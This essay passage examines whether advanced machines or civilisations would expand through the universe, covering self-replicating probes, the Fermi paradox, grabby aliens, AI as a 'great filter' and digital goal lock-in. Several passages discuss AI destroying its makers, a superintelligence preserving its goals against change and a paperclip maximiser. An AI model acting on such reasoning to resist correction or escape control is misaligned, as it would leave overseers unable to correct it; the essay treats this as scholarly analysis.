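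These considerations show that an advanced civilisation would not need to expand, but it might still want to. An agent with a fixed requirement needs less matter as it becomes more efficient. But for an agent that always wants more, efficiency makes every additional star more valuable, because a design that yields a thousand times as much thought from one star would do the same with the others. Even Ćirković's city-states watch the rest of the galaxy with small probes, and they could presumably send better-equipped ones if they changed their minds about expanding.

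The futurist John Smart thinks advanced minds go inwards because that is how civilisations develop. *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) compares their growth to that of an embryo, which passes through predictable stages. In this account, intelligence keeps moving to smaller, denser and more efficient forms, and finally to something like a black hole, which Smart suggests may be ideal for computing, collecting energy and merging with other civilisations. Civilisations that remained in ordinary space would be rare developmental failures. Smart's *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) still describes advanced intelligence everywhere as perhaps fated to enter this "inner space".

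Intelligence may well become more compact, as computers have. But embryos of one species develop alike because they inherit similar genes, and it is not clear what would make machines with different makers and goals develop alike. The owner of a dense computer could also still use the surrounding matter as fuel or to build another computer. Smart's hypothesis is especially vulnerable to the selection argument. Even "very rare" failures would be enough to fill the space that everyone else had left, so the hypothesis can explain a quiet universe only if it has no exceptions.

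### The fear of creating rivals

An agent that wants to expand might hold back because its colonies could turn against it. In Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres argues that settlers on different planets and in artificial habitats would evolve into new species. Machines might avoid biological evolution, but a colony a hundred light years away would still have to act without waiting for orders, and its goals might drift.

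Hanson expects governments especially to have this fear. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he predicts that humanity will probably create a strong world government to manage economic competition, overpopulation and changes in values. Independent colonies would undo its work, because they could allow whatever it had forbidden, and their competition might eventually overwhelm the people at home. The government might therefore ban interstellar colonies. A superintelligence in control of the Earth could reason the same way. Bostrom also mentions that a superintelligence unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that would make rebellion easier.

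The forum post *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that some inventions might allow one colony to destroy an entire galactic civilisation, for example by releasing probes that hunt down other settlements. Given hundreds of thousands of independent colonies and enough time, it is almost certain that one would do this, even if the chance for each is tiny. The post concludes that an extremely effective system of government must be in place before anyone leaves. This is a reason for restraint, though it rests on the same arithmetic as Olson's argument that restraint eventually fails.

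This is a serious reason for caution, particularly for the nearly satisfied agent, which would not accept a one-in-22,000 risk of ruin. It would matter less to an agent that always wants more, which might accept a large risk of losing its home in exchange for a galaxy run by copies of itself. But for both agents, refusing to expand does not remove the danger. Hanson notes that a single violation would defeat a ban on expansion, and that a civilisation that obeyed one would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met another that had been growing for a billion years. An agent afraid of rivals therefore has to weigh the risk of creating them against the risk that they will appear anyway. If it could make copies that reliably kept its goals, sending them out would often be the safer choice.

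### In what sense would the drive be shared?

If nearly all agents had a use for more matter, most would want to expand, but for different purposes. They could become enemies because they would want the same stars, much as two companies compete for the same customers. Instrumental convergence usually means that agents with different goals want the same resources in this way. The exceptions are agents that already have enough matter, have a short deadline, object to expanding or consider it too dangerous.

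Selection would make the drive common in another sense, because most of the settled universe could belong to expanders even if a typical agent had no wish to leave home. Similarly, most of the plants on a new volcanic island belong to species whose seeds travel well, even if most species' seeds do not. Of these routes, only inheritance would make machines want to expand for the same reasons people do.

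These senses also require different kinds of mind. An agent that expands as a means to an end, whether that end is unlimited or concerns one planet, has to compare distant futures fairly consistently and keep its goal long enough for expansion to further it. Present AI systems seem to have shallow and changeable aims, so they would be unlikely to do this on their own initiative. A machine with an inherited ambition to expand could be much less consistent. It might launch a probe while playing the part of an explorer, and the probe would keep going even if the machine dropped the part the next day.

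Selection does not require goals, and it could act on probes that copied themselves imperfectly, as it does on bacteria. Olson recalls that critics in the 1980s objected to self-replicating probes because they pictured machines so crude that they would reproduce until they had consumed everything, against their builders' interests. He answers that sensible designers would write better instructions, and that nothing fundamental prevents them from protecting those instructions against random changes. That is a reason to expect few such probes, but a single one that escaped could spread as widely as one with goals.

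## How far could they spread, and why do we see no sign that others have?

A single probe could transform much of the universe only if it and its copies could cross the distances between galaxies. Known physics seems to allow this, and it would take only a small share of the energy available to anyone who controlled the output of a star. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a plan in which a civilisation takes Mercury apart, surrounds the Sun with collectors and launches probes to every galaxy they could reach. Armstrong and Sandberg meant to show what is possible, not to forecast what will happen. But if humans or their machines could do this, earlier civilisations could have done it too, and astronomers have found no sign that any did.

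### A plan for reaching every galaxy

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that engineers will eventually be able to imitate anything found in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task people can. The most important part of their probe is the replicator, which lands on an asteroid, gathers sunlight and raw materials, and builds larger machines and copies of itself. They give it a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and arms. Their model is the acorn, which is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for making more acorns. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram. DNA can hold nearly a billion trillion bits per gram, so storing the replicator's instructions would not be a problem.

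The energy for the launches would come from a Dyson swarm, a mass of solar collectors that surround a star and capture most of its light. Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which power machines that mine the planet and make more collectors. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power, that a tenth of this power lifts rock off the planet, that half of the rock is usable, and that turning the rock into working collectors takes five years.

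By a rough calculation, the swarm would surround the Sun in about 30 years. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 billion watts, of which about 300 million go into lifting rock. Each kilogram takes about 9 million joules to lift, so the collectors can lift 33 kilograms a second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that is enough for roughly 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Six five-year rounds of growth at this rate would complete the swarm. In Armstrong and Sandberg's more careful simulation, the process takes 31 years, and most of Mercury disappears in the last four. The exact figures matter little because the growth is exponential. Even if each round multiplied the collectors only by ten, the swarm would be complete in about 85 years.

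Electromagnetic guns or lasers would then launch the probes, so they would need to carry fuel only for braking. Each probe would fly straight to its target galaxy instead of hopping from star to star, since a longer flight through empty space takes more time but hardly any more energy. Speed matters because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. The table shows four versions of the plan and how long the launches in each would use the swarm's entire output.

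| How the probe brakes | Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4,400 years |
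| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 750 years |

A probe without a rocket would rely on the expansion of space to slow it relative to its destination, so this version would work only for the most distant galaxies. After landing, each replicator would build its own swarm and send probes to the other stars in its new galaxy. Two or three generations of probes would reach nearly every star.

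### The weakest parts of the plan

The 30-gram replicator is a bold assumption. An acorn grows in soil and air that living things have shaped over billions of years, but a replicator would have to start from bare rock. Armstrong and Sandberg repeat the calculation with a replicator of 500 tonnes, the mass in a detailed 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas. The launches would then take up to 11,400 years of the swarm's energy output. A civilisation that spent only 1% of its energy on them would need about a million years, a short delay compared with the age of the universe.

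Braking is harder. If *v* is the probe's speed and *w* is the speed of its rocket exhaust, both as fractions of light speed, then

launch mass ÷ arriving mass = e^(artanh(*v*)/*w*),

where artanh(*v*) is close to *v* at low speeds but grows without limit as *v* approaches 1. For the fission rocket, *w* is about 0.04, so stopping from half the speed of light takes about a million grams of probe for every gram that arrives. If the exhaust were a fifth slower, the launch mass would be about 30 times greater. To stop 30 grams from 99% of light speed, a fission rocket would have to outweigh Jupiter. A magnetic sail might avoid this problem by using a large magnetic field to push against the thin gas around the target galaxy, which takes no fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg leave such sails out of their main design because they want to rely on more conventional technology.

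The other danger is dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

e^(*d* × *A* × *ρ*),

where *d* is the distance, *A* is the area that the probe presents to the dust ahead, and *ρ* is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. Armstrong and Sandberg assume an area of one square centimetre and get about 31 probes for the farthest galaxies, which they round up to 40. But if there were ten times as much dust, or the probe presented ten times the area, the number would rise to 31¹⁰, or hundreds of trillions per galaxy. They acknowledge that with this much dust, even leaving our own small group of galaxies would be difficult.

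Shielding could help, and a civilisation with a Dyson swarm would have the energy to launch a lot of it. Suppose each probe weighed 50 tonnes, mostly shielding, and the civilisation launched a thousand of them at each of a billion galaxies at 90% of light speed. At Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiencies, launching these trillion probes would use about three years of the swarm's energy output. So energy is probably not the main obstacle. It is much less certain that any machine could survive billions of years of radiation and wear, even if it could repair itself, because the repair equipment would wear out too.

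Travel within our own galaxy is far easier than travel between galaxies. A probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light would reach the nearest stars in less than 50 years, and could stop there to repair and copy itself. So the case that machines could fill the Milky Way is much stronger than the case that they could fill the reachable universe, the region that something leaving Earth now could ever reach.

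### When colonies can no longer call home

Even if the probes worked perfectly, most of them might never be able to report back. Olson (2022) explains why in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*. A light signal that left Earth now could eventually reach places that are at present up to 16.6 billion light years away, a distance Olson calls *R*max. For a probe to report back, the distance light could cover during its outward journey and the distance light could cover during its message home must add up to no more than *R*max.

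Suppose that a colony is a distance *R*ₙ from home, and that the front of the expansion moves at a fraction *v* of light speed. Getting there uses *R*ₙ/*v* of the budget, and each message between the colony and home uses another *R*ₙ. If there is just enough time for *n* messages, sent in turn and starting with one from the colony, then

*R*ₙ/*v* + *nR*ₙ = *R*max,

so

*R*ₙ = *vR*max / (1 + *vn*).

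With *n* = 0, this gives the edge of the whole civilisation, *vR*max. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the share of the civilisation within *R*ₙ is 1/(1 + *vn*)³. If the civilisation expands at half the speed of light, 1/1.5³ of it, or about 30%, can send at least one message home.

| Speed of expansion, as a share of light speed | Final radius, in billions of light years | Share that can never signal home | Share that can signal home and get a reply |
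|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 25% | 58% |
| 20% | 3.3 | 42% | 36% |
| 50% | 8.3 | 70% | 13% |
| Nearly 100% | 16.6 | 88% (7/8) | 4% |

At half the speed of light, Olson's civilisation reaches about twice as far as Armstrong and Sandberg's probes. This is because Olson assumes new colonies keep launching probes at full speed, while a single coasting probe gradually slows relative to the galaxies around it.

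The limit matters most to an agent whose goals are local. Bostrom argued that even an agent that cared only about its home planet might expand indefinitely to gain computing power and protection. But nothing a colony did beyond *R*₁ could affect the home planet. The colony couldn't send back energy or the results of calculations. It couldn't help with defence either, because an attack launched from there after the colony arrived would never reach home. As Olson points out, such an agent would gain nothing by expanding further, so even a slight drawback should stop it.

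*R*₁ is a firm limit, and for an agent expanding at nearly the speed of light it would be 8.3 billion light years, a distance that takes in nearly a billion large galaxies. The useful region would be smaller because a colony needs time to build something worth having before it reports back. To end the expansion at *R*₁, the agent would need its colonies to obey an order to stop. If each colony had its own reasons for settling the next galaxy, the expansion would continue even though the original agent had nothing to gain. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible, wherever they were, would have no reason to stop at *R*₁.

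### The Hart–Tipler argument

If spreading is this easy, the absence of visitors needs an explanation. People often call this the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, but Michael Hart was apparently the first to publish the argument that since aliens are not here, they do not exist. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), Hart calculated in 1975 that a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could spread through the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, and even a civilisation that began expanding a hundred million years ago would have had plenty of time to reach us.

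Hart was thinking mainly of living colonists. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermis Nor a Paradox* (2016) notes that he mentioned robots in only one sentence. In 1980 Tipler based the argument mainly on self-replicating machines, and he soon concluded that humans are probably the only intelligent species in the universe. He estimated that the machines would need about 200 million years to fill the galaxy, much longer than Hart's figure but still a small part of the galaxy's age.

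Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that any species clever enough to build such probes would see the danger and decide not to. As *Cosmological thinking* (2010) explains, they calculated that if the number of probes grew exponentially, a single one could turn the whole mass of the galaxy into copies of itself within two million years. They also suggested that some civilisations might build machines to hunt the probes down.

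Restraint explains the absence of probes only if every civilisation practises it, and designers could limit the copying instead of giving up the probes. Building other probes to hunt them would probably not solve the problem. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that the two populations would rise and fall like those of foxes and rabbits, without the hunted probes dying out. If anything, Sagan and Newman's figures make the absence of visitors more informative, because we could not have missed the effects of a careless launch. The galaxy's survival therefore suggests that nobody in it has released probes that copy themselves without limit.

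We may see no sign of others because their expansion is patchy. In 1998 Geoffrey Landis proposed that if settlers can travel only so far and some colonies lose interest in expanding, large regions may stay empty, and Earth could be in one of them. This is quite plausible for living settlers looking for pleasant planets, but Kipping (2026) argues in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that it is less plausible for machines, which can use many more kinds of worlds.

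The astronomer David Kipping also extends the argument to the whole universe, using only three quantities: how often galaxies launch a wave of probes, how fast the waves travel, and when the first could have begun. If *X* is the average number of waves that would have reached any given galaxy by now, counting any that began there, the share of galaxies already filled is

1 − e^(−*X*).

Suppose that waves of expansion could launch from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and that they travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Half of the universe would now be full if just one galaxy in a million had ever launched one. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. A half-full universe would also be an unlikely coincidence, because launches ten times as common would have filled 99.9% of galaxies.

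Our own existence is only weak evidence that expanding machines are rare, a problem Kipping discusses at length. If the waves prevent new intelligent life from evolving, anyone who asks this question must live somewhere they have not reached, whether the universe is almost empty or almost full. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this effect. One rule, the self-indication assumption, favours theories on which there are more observers in our situation. By this rule, Kipping finds that the most favoured universe is about 63% full, because it has both many civilisations and enough room for them to arise. To learn more, we have to look at the galaxies we can see.

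### Searching for waste heat

A civilisation that used most of a galaxy's starlight would eventually give off that energy as heat, so the galaxy would look unusually dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. Astronomers have searched for such galaxies in data from the WISE space telescope. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, reports that the largest search covered about 100,000 galaxies and found none that a civilisation had taken over.

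A search of 100,000 galaxies is weak evidence if only one galaxy in a million ever launches a wave of expansion. Olson modelled 81 scenarios with different expansion speeds and histories of life. In nearly all of them, the nearest visible expanding civilisation would be at least 250 million light years away, and often much farther. So a search of nearby galaxies would usually find nothing, even if the universe contained many such civilisations.

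Very fast expansion would be difficult to see from any distance, because the probes would arrive soon after the first light that revealed them. The equations in Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, make this precise. For every expanding civilisation that should already have reached us, there should on average be

(1 − *v*³) / *v*³

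others that we could see but that have not yet arrived. At 10% of light speed that is 999, at 50% it is 7, and at 90% it is only about 0.4. An empty sky is therefore good evidence against many slow, conspicuous civilisations but says little about fast ones.

### Grabby aliens

Robin Hanson has used the absence of visible aliens to estimate how common expanding civilisations are. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call a civilisation "grabby" if it keeps expanding, visibly changes the regions it controls and prevents civilisations like ours from arising there. Their model has three parameters: how strongly the chance of advanced life increases with time, how often grabby civilisations appear, and how fast they expand.

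They base the first on the idea that life had to pass through several very unlikely "hard steps", such as the origin of complex cells. If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. If *n* is 6, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long as the Earth would be a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last roughly two thousand times as long. Most civilisations should therefore arise in the very distant future, so it is puzzling that humans are here so soon. Hanson and colleagues suggest that there is a deadline, since if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that evolves in an empty region has to do so early.

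The model of grabby civilisations estimates how often they appear by assuming that humanity arose at a typical date for such civilisations to begin. We see none, and slowly expanding ones would cover large parts of the sky, so they probably expand faster than half the speed of light. The model then implies that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, that roughly one galaxy in a million gives rise to one, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

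These results are less certain than their precision suggests. Kipping notes that other researchers have strongly challenged the hard-steps idea, and without several hard steps our early arrival is much less puzzling. Planets around small, long-lived stars may also be poor places for life, although Hanson and colleagues reply that this solves the puzzle only if we rule out nearly all such planets. More importantly, treating humanity's date as a typical starting date for grabby civilisations presupposes that such civilisations exist. The model describes what they would be like if they explained our early arrival, but it isn't independent evidence that any machine has ever expanded.

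### Perhaps nobody else is there

A simpler explanation is that we are alone. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord have argued that the Fermi paradox comes from treating very uncertain numbers as if we knew them. The usual calculation multiplies the number of suitable planets by the chance of life, the chance of intelligence and so on. Using a single best guess for each number can give a large number of civilisations, even when the evidence leaves a large chance that there are none. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) reports that the three find it plausible that humans are alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe.

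For example, suppose life is either common, in which case the galaxy has 1,000 other civilisations, or extremely rare, in which case it has none. If we consider both equally likely, the average number of other civilisations is 500, but there is still a 50% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, so finding nobody would not be a paradox.

Armstrong and Sandberg argued in 2013 that easy travel between galaxies makes it harder to accept that we are alone. They calculated that probes launched up to five billion years ago at 99% of light speed could have reached us from 388 million galaxies, so life must be rare enough to explain why we see no sign of it from any of them. But considering 388 million galaxies instead of one means civilisations must be rarer by less than nine powers of ten, a small part of the 110 powers of ten over which Olson and Ord allow the rate at which they appear to vary.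 Since nobody knows how likely life is to begin, being alone still seems the least surprising explanation.

### Does AI destroy civilisations before they spread?

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the radio astronomer Michael Garrett proposes that AI could explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. He argues that AI develops much faster than space travel, so a civilisation would have to survive superintelligence before it had settled other planets as a precaution. If most civilisations failed, they would send out radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. On optimistic assumptions about life, the number of civilisations broadcasting in our galaxy at any time is about 0.01 times the number of years each one broadcasts, so there would be only one or two.

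One objection is that a machine that destroyed its makers would still exist and could go on to build a Dyson swarm and launch probes. We would then have to explain why we see no machines instead of why we see no aliens. Garrett's own paper describes machine civilisations as especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy, which strengthens the objection. The disaster explains the silence only if it also stops the machines. Garrett describes one that might, in which rival groups give AI control of their weapons and start a nuclear war that destroys both sides.

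A war like this is possible, but to explain the silence it would have to happen to nearly every civilisation. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that the gap between inventing dangerous technologies and launching the first probes could be as short as a few decades. Some civilisations might also settle their own solar system before developing advanced AI, which would make them harder to wipe out. If civilisations were common, even a few survivors could fill the galaxy. Garrett's proposal therefore works best if civilisations are already rare, in which case we hardly need it to explain the silence. It also doesn't support the idea that machines usually take over and expand, since it requires them to fail.

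In a later paper, *Blink and you'll miss it*, Garrett (2025) suggests that machine civilisations may be common and long-lived but hard to notice. He supposes that we can detect a technology only from the time it becomes powerful enough until it is replaced by one we can't detect. If technology improves a million-fold in that time, we would have about 100 years to notice it if its power doubles every five years, and about 20 if it doubles every year. This is a good reason not to expect radio signals from advanced machines, but it doesn't explain the absence of Dyson swarms well, because a civilisation that changes how it communicates still gives off heat. Garrett therefore recommends looking for waste heat.

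### Quiet expansion

Machines might also spread without attracting attention. The independent researcher Sergey Ivliev imagines advanced civilisations sending out small probes to serve as archives, observatories and backups. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed would need about as much energy as a square kilometre of solar collectors near the Earth receives in nine hours. Such probes could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. They would copy themselves slowly, use little power and leave the stars' light unchanged.

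Ivliev is replying to the astronomer Sergei Popov, who suggested in 2026 that civilisations would eventually let AI make their largest decisions, and that a rational AI would see no point in a galactic empire built for prestige. Ivliev agrees about the empire but thinks that a rational AI would still want backups. If *p* is the chance of a disaster that would otherwise destroy the civilisation, *V* is the value of surviving it, and *c* is the cost of the backups, measured on the same scale, then sending them makes sense when

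*pV* > *c*.

Since the probes would take so little energy, even a small risk would justify sending them. This argument leaves out the danger that distant copies might become rivals, which could matter much more than the energy used. It also assumes that the civilisation cares about the distant future.

Quiet expansion would explain why searches for waste heat find nothing. But Ivliev argues that if an old civilisation had spread this way, some of its probes should be in our solar system. Because none have been found, he concludes that probably no such civilisation arose within reach of us. That seems too confident, since people have searched very little of the solar system for small objects, and an inactive 10-kilogram probe on an asteroid would be almost impossible to find.

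The idea also fits some goals much better than others. An agent that wanted backups, information or early warning of rivals could leave nearly all the stars alone. One that wanted as many paperclips or as much computation as possible would waste most of its resources by letting starlight escape into space, unless it had a reason to hide or was waiting for the universe to cool. Searches for waste heat therefore mainly test for machines that always want more resources, which are the kind most people have in mind when they argue that nearly any goal leads to expansion.

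### What can we learn about machines from an empty sky?

For us to see an expanding machine, life must have begun and produced a civilisation that survived long enough to build one. The machine must have been able to expand and wanted to, and its expansion must be visible and near enough to us. From seeing none, we can infer only that this whole sequence has not happened often, not which step usually fails. Olson and Ord make the same point by using a single number for the share of civilisations that expand, whatever stops the rest.

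How much we learn about motives therefore depends on how many civilisations we think there have been. Suppose we think it equally likely that advanced machines nearly always expand and that they never do. If civilisations are so rare that the sky had a 99.9% chance of looking empty either way, seeing an empty sky leaves both probabilities at almost exactly 50%. If civilisations are common enough that the sky would have only a 50% chance of looking empty if machines nearly always expand, the probability that they do falls to 33%. If that chance is one in a thousand, the probability falls to about 0.1%. These figures ignore the fact that observers can't evolve in places machines have already taken, so our beliefs should probably change less than this.

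The evidence also concerns other species' machines, which might have very different goals from machines that people train on human writing. A machine that took over the Earth and then stayed there would be invisible to distant astronomers. Finding radio signals or ruins from a civilisation that had not expanded would be much more informative. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, we should expect at least one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in ten thousand civilisations goes on to expand.

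## Would they try to last for ever, and would their goals last?

Filling the reachable universe would take billions of years, far longer than any human institution has lasted. The machines that finished the job might not have the same goals as the first one, because a particular machine, its line of copies and its goals could each last without the others. Similarly, a monastic order can continue for centuries after its first monks die, even as its beliefs slowly change.

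### What would an agent try to preserve?

Most goals are more likely to be achieved if something survives to pursue them, but it need not be one particular machine. Bostrom argues that for software agents, keeping the same final goal is more fundamental than keeping the same body. If a fire destroyed a paperclip-making machine and an exact copy took over, paperclip production would hardly suffer. Changing the machine's goal to melting paperclips down would be worse, by its original goal, than the fire. This seems strange to people because most of them value their own survival for its own sake. Software agents might also swap memories and skills so freely that it would be hard to say where one ended and another began. Bostrom suggests that it might then make more sense to tell them apart by their goals than by their bodies or memories.

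Gallow found that randomly chosen desires tend to favour their own preservation, but an agent would not always protect its goal. A machine that wants only to win a particular chess tournament has no reason to preserve itself or its goal after the tournament, except perhaps to check the result.

An agent might also let a better successor replace it. Suppose a machine expects to achieve 60% of what it wants. A new version would achieve 90% of that if it had the same goal, and nothing if it did not. The machine should hand over if it is more than two-thirds sure that the new version shares its goal, since 2/3 × 90% is 60%. It should be more certain than that if a successor with the wrong goal would do harm. A machine that redesigns itself therefore faces much the same problem as human developers, who must give a new system the right goal, and it might put off improving itself until it had solved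 that problem.

An agent may have further reasons to change its final goals. Bostrom points out that it may miss good bargains if nobody trusts it to keep its side. It could solve this by adopting promise-keeping as a final goal and letting others inspect the change. An agent might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might delete part of a complicated goal to save storage, if that part was very unlikely to affect a decision. Bostrom gives the human example of people who decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, although they don't yet care much about children. An agent living among equals would have more of these reasons than a singleton, which has nobody to bargain with.

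### How copies could outlast any single machine

If accidents have a 10% chance of destroying a machine in any century, its chance of lasting 100 centuries is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) shows how much copying can help. Suppose accidents strike *N* copies independently, and the survivors replace any losses before the next century begins. The chance of losing every copy in any given century is then 0.1ᴺ, which is one in 100,000 for five copies.

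A fixed number of copies would still fail eventually, because the same small risk returns every century. The number has to grow for the line to have a chance of lasting for ever, but Sandberg and Armstrong prove that it can grow as slowly as the logarithm of time. An agent could keep two copies for the first ten centuries, four until the hundredth, six until the thousandth, and so on. After a trillion years it would have only 22 copies, but its line would have about a 90% chance of never ending.

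This depends on the accidents being independent. Some dangers might be shared by every copy, such as a fault in the system that replaces lost ones. If a shared danger had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every copy in any given century, the line would have only an even chance of lasting 70 million years, however many copies there were. The agent could run several independent replacement systems, and others to repair them, but Sandberg and Armstrong expect shared dangers to dominate in the end. Distance makes many dangers independent, so an agent that wanted its line to last would have a reason to settle other stars, though perhaps not very many.

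### Can copying also keep a goal fixed?

A line of machines can survive while its goals change completely. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research group Forethought dates to October 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that digital minds could prevent such change. They think that once AI can do what human minds do, it will be technically feasible to preserve detailed goals and build institutions that pursue them competently for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They call this lock-in. Human institutions drift from their original goals partly because their founders die and each generation learns the founders' aims imperfectly. A digital mind does not age, and an institution could store exact copies of it in many places.

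Majority voting shows how well copies can protect information. Suppose that each stored copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping during a year, and that a yearly check resets all the copies to the majority value. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them flipped, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The table applies this to a goal that takes a billion bits to describe.

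| Number of copies | Chance that the majority is wrong about a bit | Errors to expect in the whole description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10 million a year |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 300,000 a year |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 a year |
| 21 | 1 in 31 million billion | One in 31 million years |
| 41 | 1 in 4.5 × 10³⁰ | One in 4.5 billion trillion years |

Real storage is much more reliable than this, so it would need fewer copies. Copies of a whole mind could vote on decisions in the same way and overrule any that malfunctioned. An institution could also keep an untouched original, compare working copies with it, and restart it to ask what it thought of its successors' plans.

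Voting corrects only independent faults, though. If all the copies began with the same flaw, voting would preserve it. An enemy that rewrote 11 of 21 copies would turn the vote against the original goal. Finnveden and colleagues therefore imagine an institution with enough economic and military power to defend itself against any rival.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, the blogger Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it had no detailed technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* largely fills that gap on how goals could be stored. It is harder to be confident about how a stored goal would apply to a changing world.

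### Where drift could come from

Even a perfect record of a goal may not settle what the goal requires in situations nobody foresaw. Suppose a machine wants as many happy people as possible and then learns to run human minds on computers. It would have to decide whether two identical copies of a happy mind count as two happy people or one. Bostrom mentions that an agent may have to translate its goal into new terms when its basic picture of the world changes. A vote among exact copies of the machine wouldn't help, because they would all give the same answer or all be at a loss. The machine could restart its stored original and ask, but the original would first have to learn about copied minds, and its answer might depend on how its teachers explained them.

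Learning creates a similar difficulty, because an agent must keep learning to handle new situations well, but learning may change its goals as well as its knowledge. Developers can already store a language model without error, but the same model may act quite differently in different situations, and storing a machine perfectly preserves its goal only if it had a settled goal to begin with.

Competition is another source of drift. At the front of Hanson's interstellar expansion, colonies that changed their goals in ways that helped them spread would outpace those that kept their original goals. A singleton could prevent this at home but would find colonies harder to control. Olson calculates how many messages, each answering the last, could pass between the Milky Way and other galaxies before the expansion of space cut them off. For the nearest large galaxy outside our own group, about six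 million light years away, the limit is roughly 2,770. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, it is about 70, and the most distant colonies could not send any.

Each colony could carry its own copy of the original mind, so it would not need to contact home to check for errors. But two colonies might answer the question about copied minds differently and never resolve the disagreement. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, think decisions made before launch could still bind distant colonies, especially if self-enforcing. They add that a civilisation unsure of its values might let its colonies pursue alternatives, since it could not renegotiate the plan later.

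Lock-in therefore seems most plausible for a single powerful agent with a simple goal and copies close enough to consult, and least plausible for a complicated goal that many distant, competing colonies have to interpret. Even if their goals drift, colonies could keep spreading for reasons of their own.

### How long could thinking continue?

Even an agent with perfect copies and a perfectly stable goal would need energy. Freeman Dyson (1979) estimates in *Time without end* that the longest-lived stars will have burned out and cooled within about 10¹⁴ years, roughly 7,000 times the age of the universe. A machine that had stored fuel could continue much longer. If the particles in atoms are stable, Dyson expects most stars to drift out of their galaxies after about 10¹⁹ years, and black holes as heavy as the Sun to evaporate after about 10⁶⁴ years. If protons decay, all ordinary matter will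 eventually disappear, though Sandberg and colleagues put this at least 10³⁴ years away.

Dyson, a physicist, asked whether life could last for ever on a limited supply of energy. He assumed that consciousness depends on structure rather than a particular material, and that a suitably redesigned mind at half the temperature would think the same thoughts at half the speed. Each thought would then take half the energy, so the mind would use energy at a quarter of the rate. By cooling as the universe cooled, it could make its energy last much longer.

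However, a cold mind has trouble getting rid of its waste heat. The heat it produces falls with the square of its temperature, but the most it can radiate falls with the cube, so below a certain temperature it would overheat. Dyson's solution was hibernation. The mind would think for a while, then sleep while it radiated the heat away. If *T* is its temperature and *g* is the share of time it spends awake, then

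thoughts per year ∝ *g* × *T*, and energy per year ∝ *g* × *T*².

In Dyson's example, *g* and *T* both fall in proportion to *t*^(−3/8), where *t* is the age of the universe. Thoughts per year then fall as *t*^(−3/4), so their total grows without limit. Energy use falls faster, as *t*^(−9/8), so the total energy used stays finite. Thinking would become extremely slow, and the universe would have to become 10,000 times as old for the total number of thoughts to grow tenfold. But a society as complex as present-day humanity could continue for ever on the energy that the Sun gives off in about eight hours.

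Dyson also wanted such a society to keep learning, which is harder. A fixed amount of matter can hold only a limited amount of digital memory, so the society would eventually have to forget old things to learn new ones. He proposed using analogue memory instead, such as the angle between two stars, which the society could set and measure ever more precisely as the stars moved apart.

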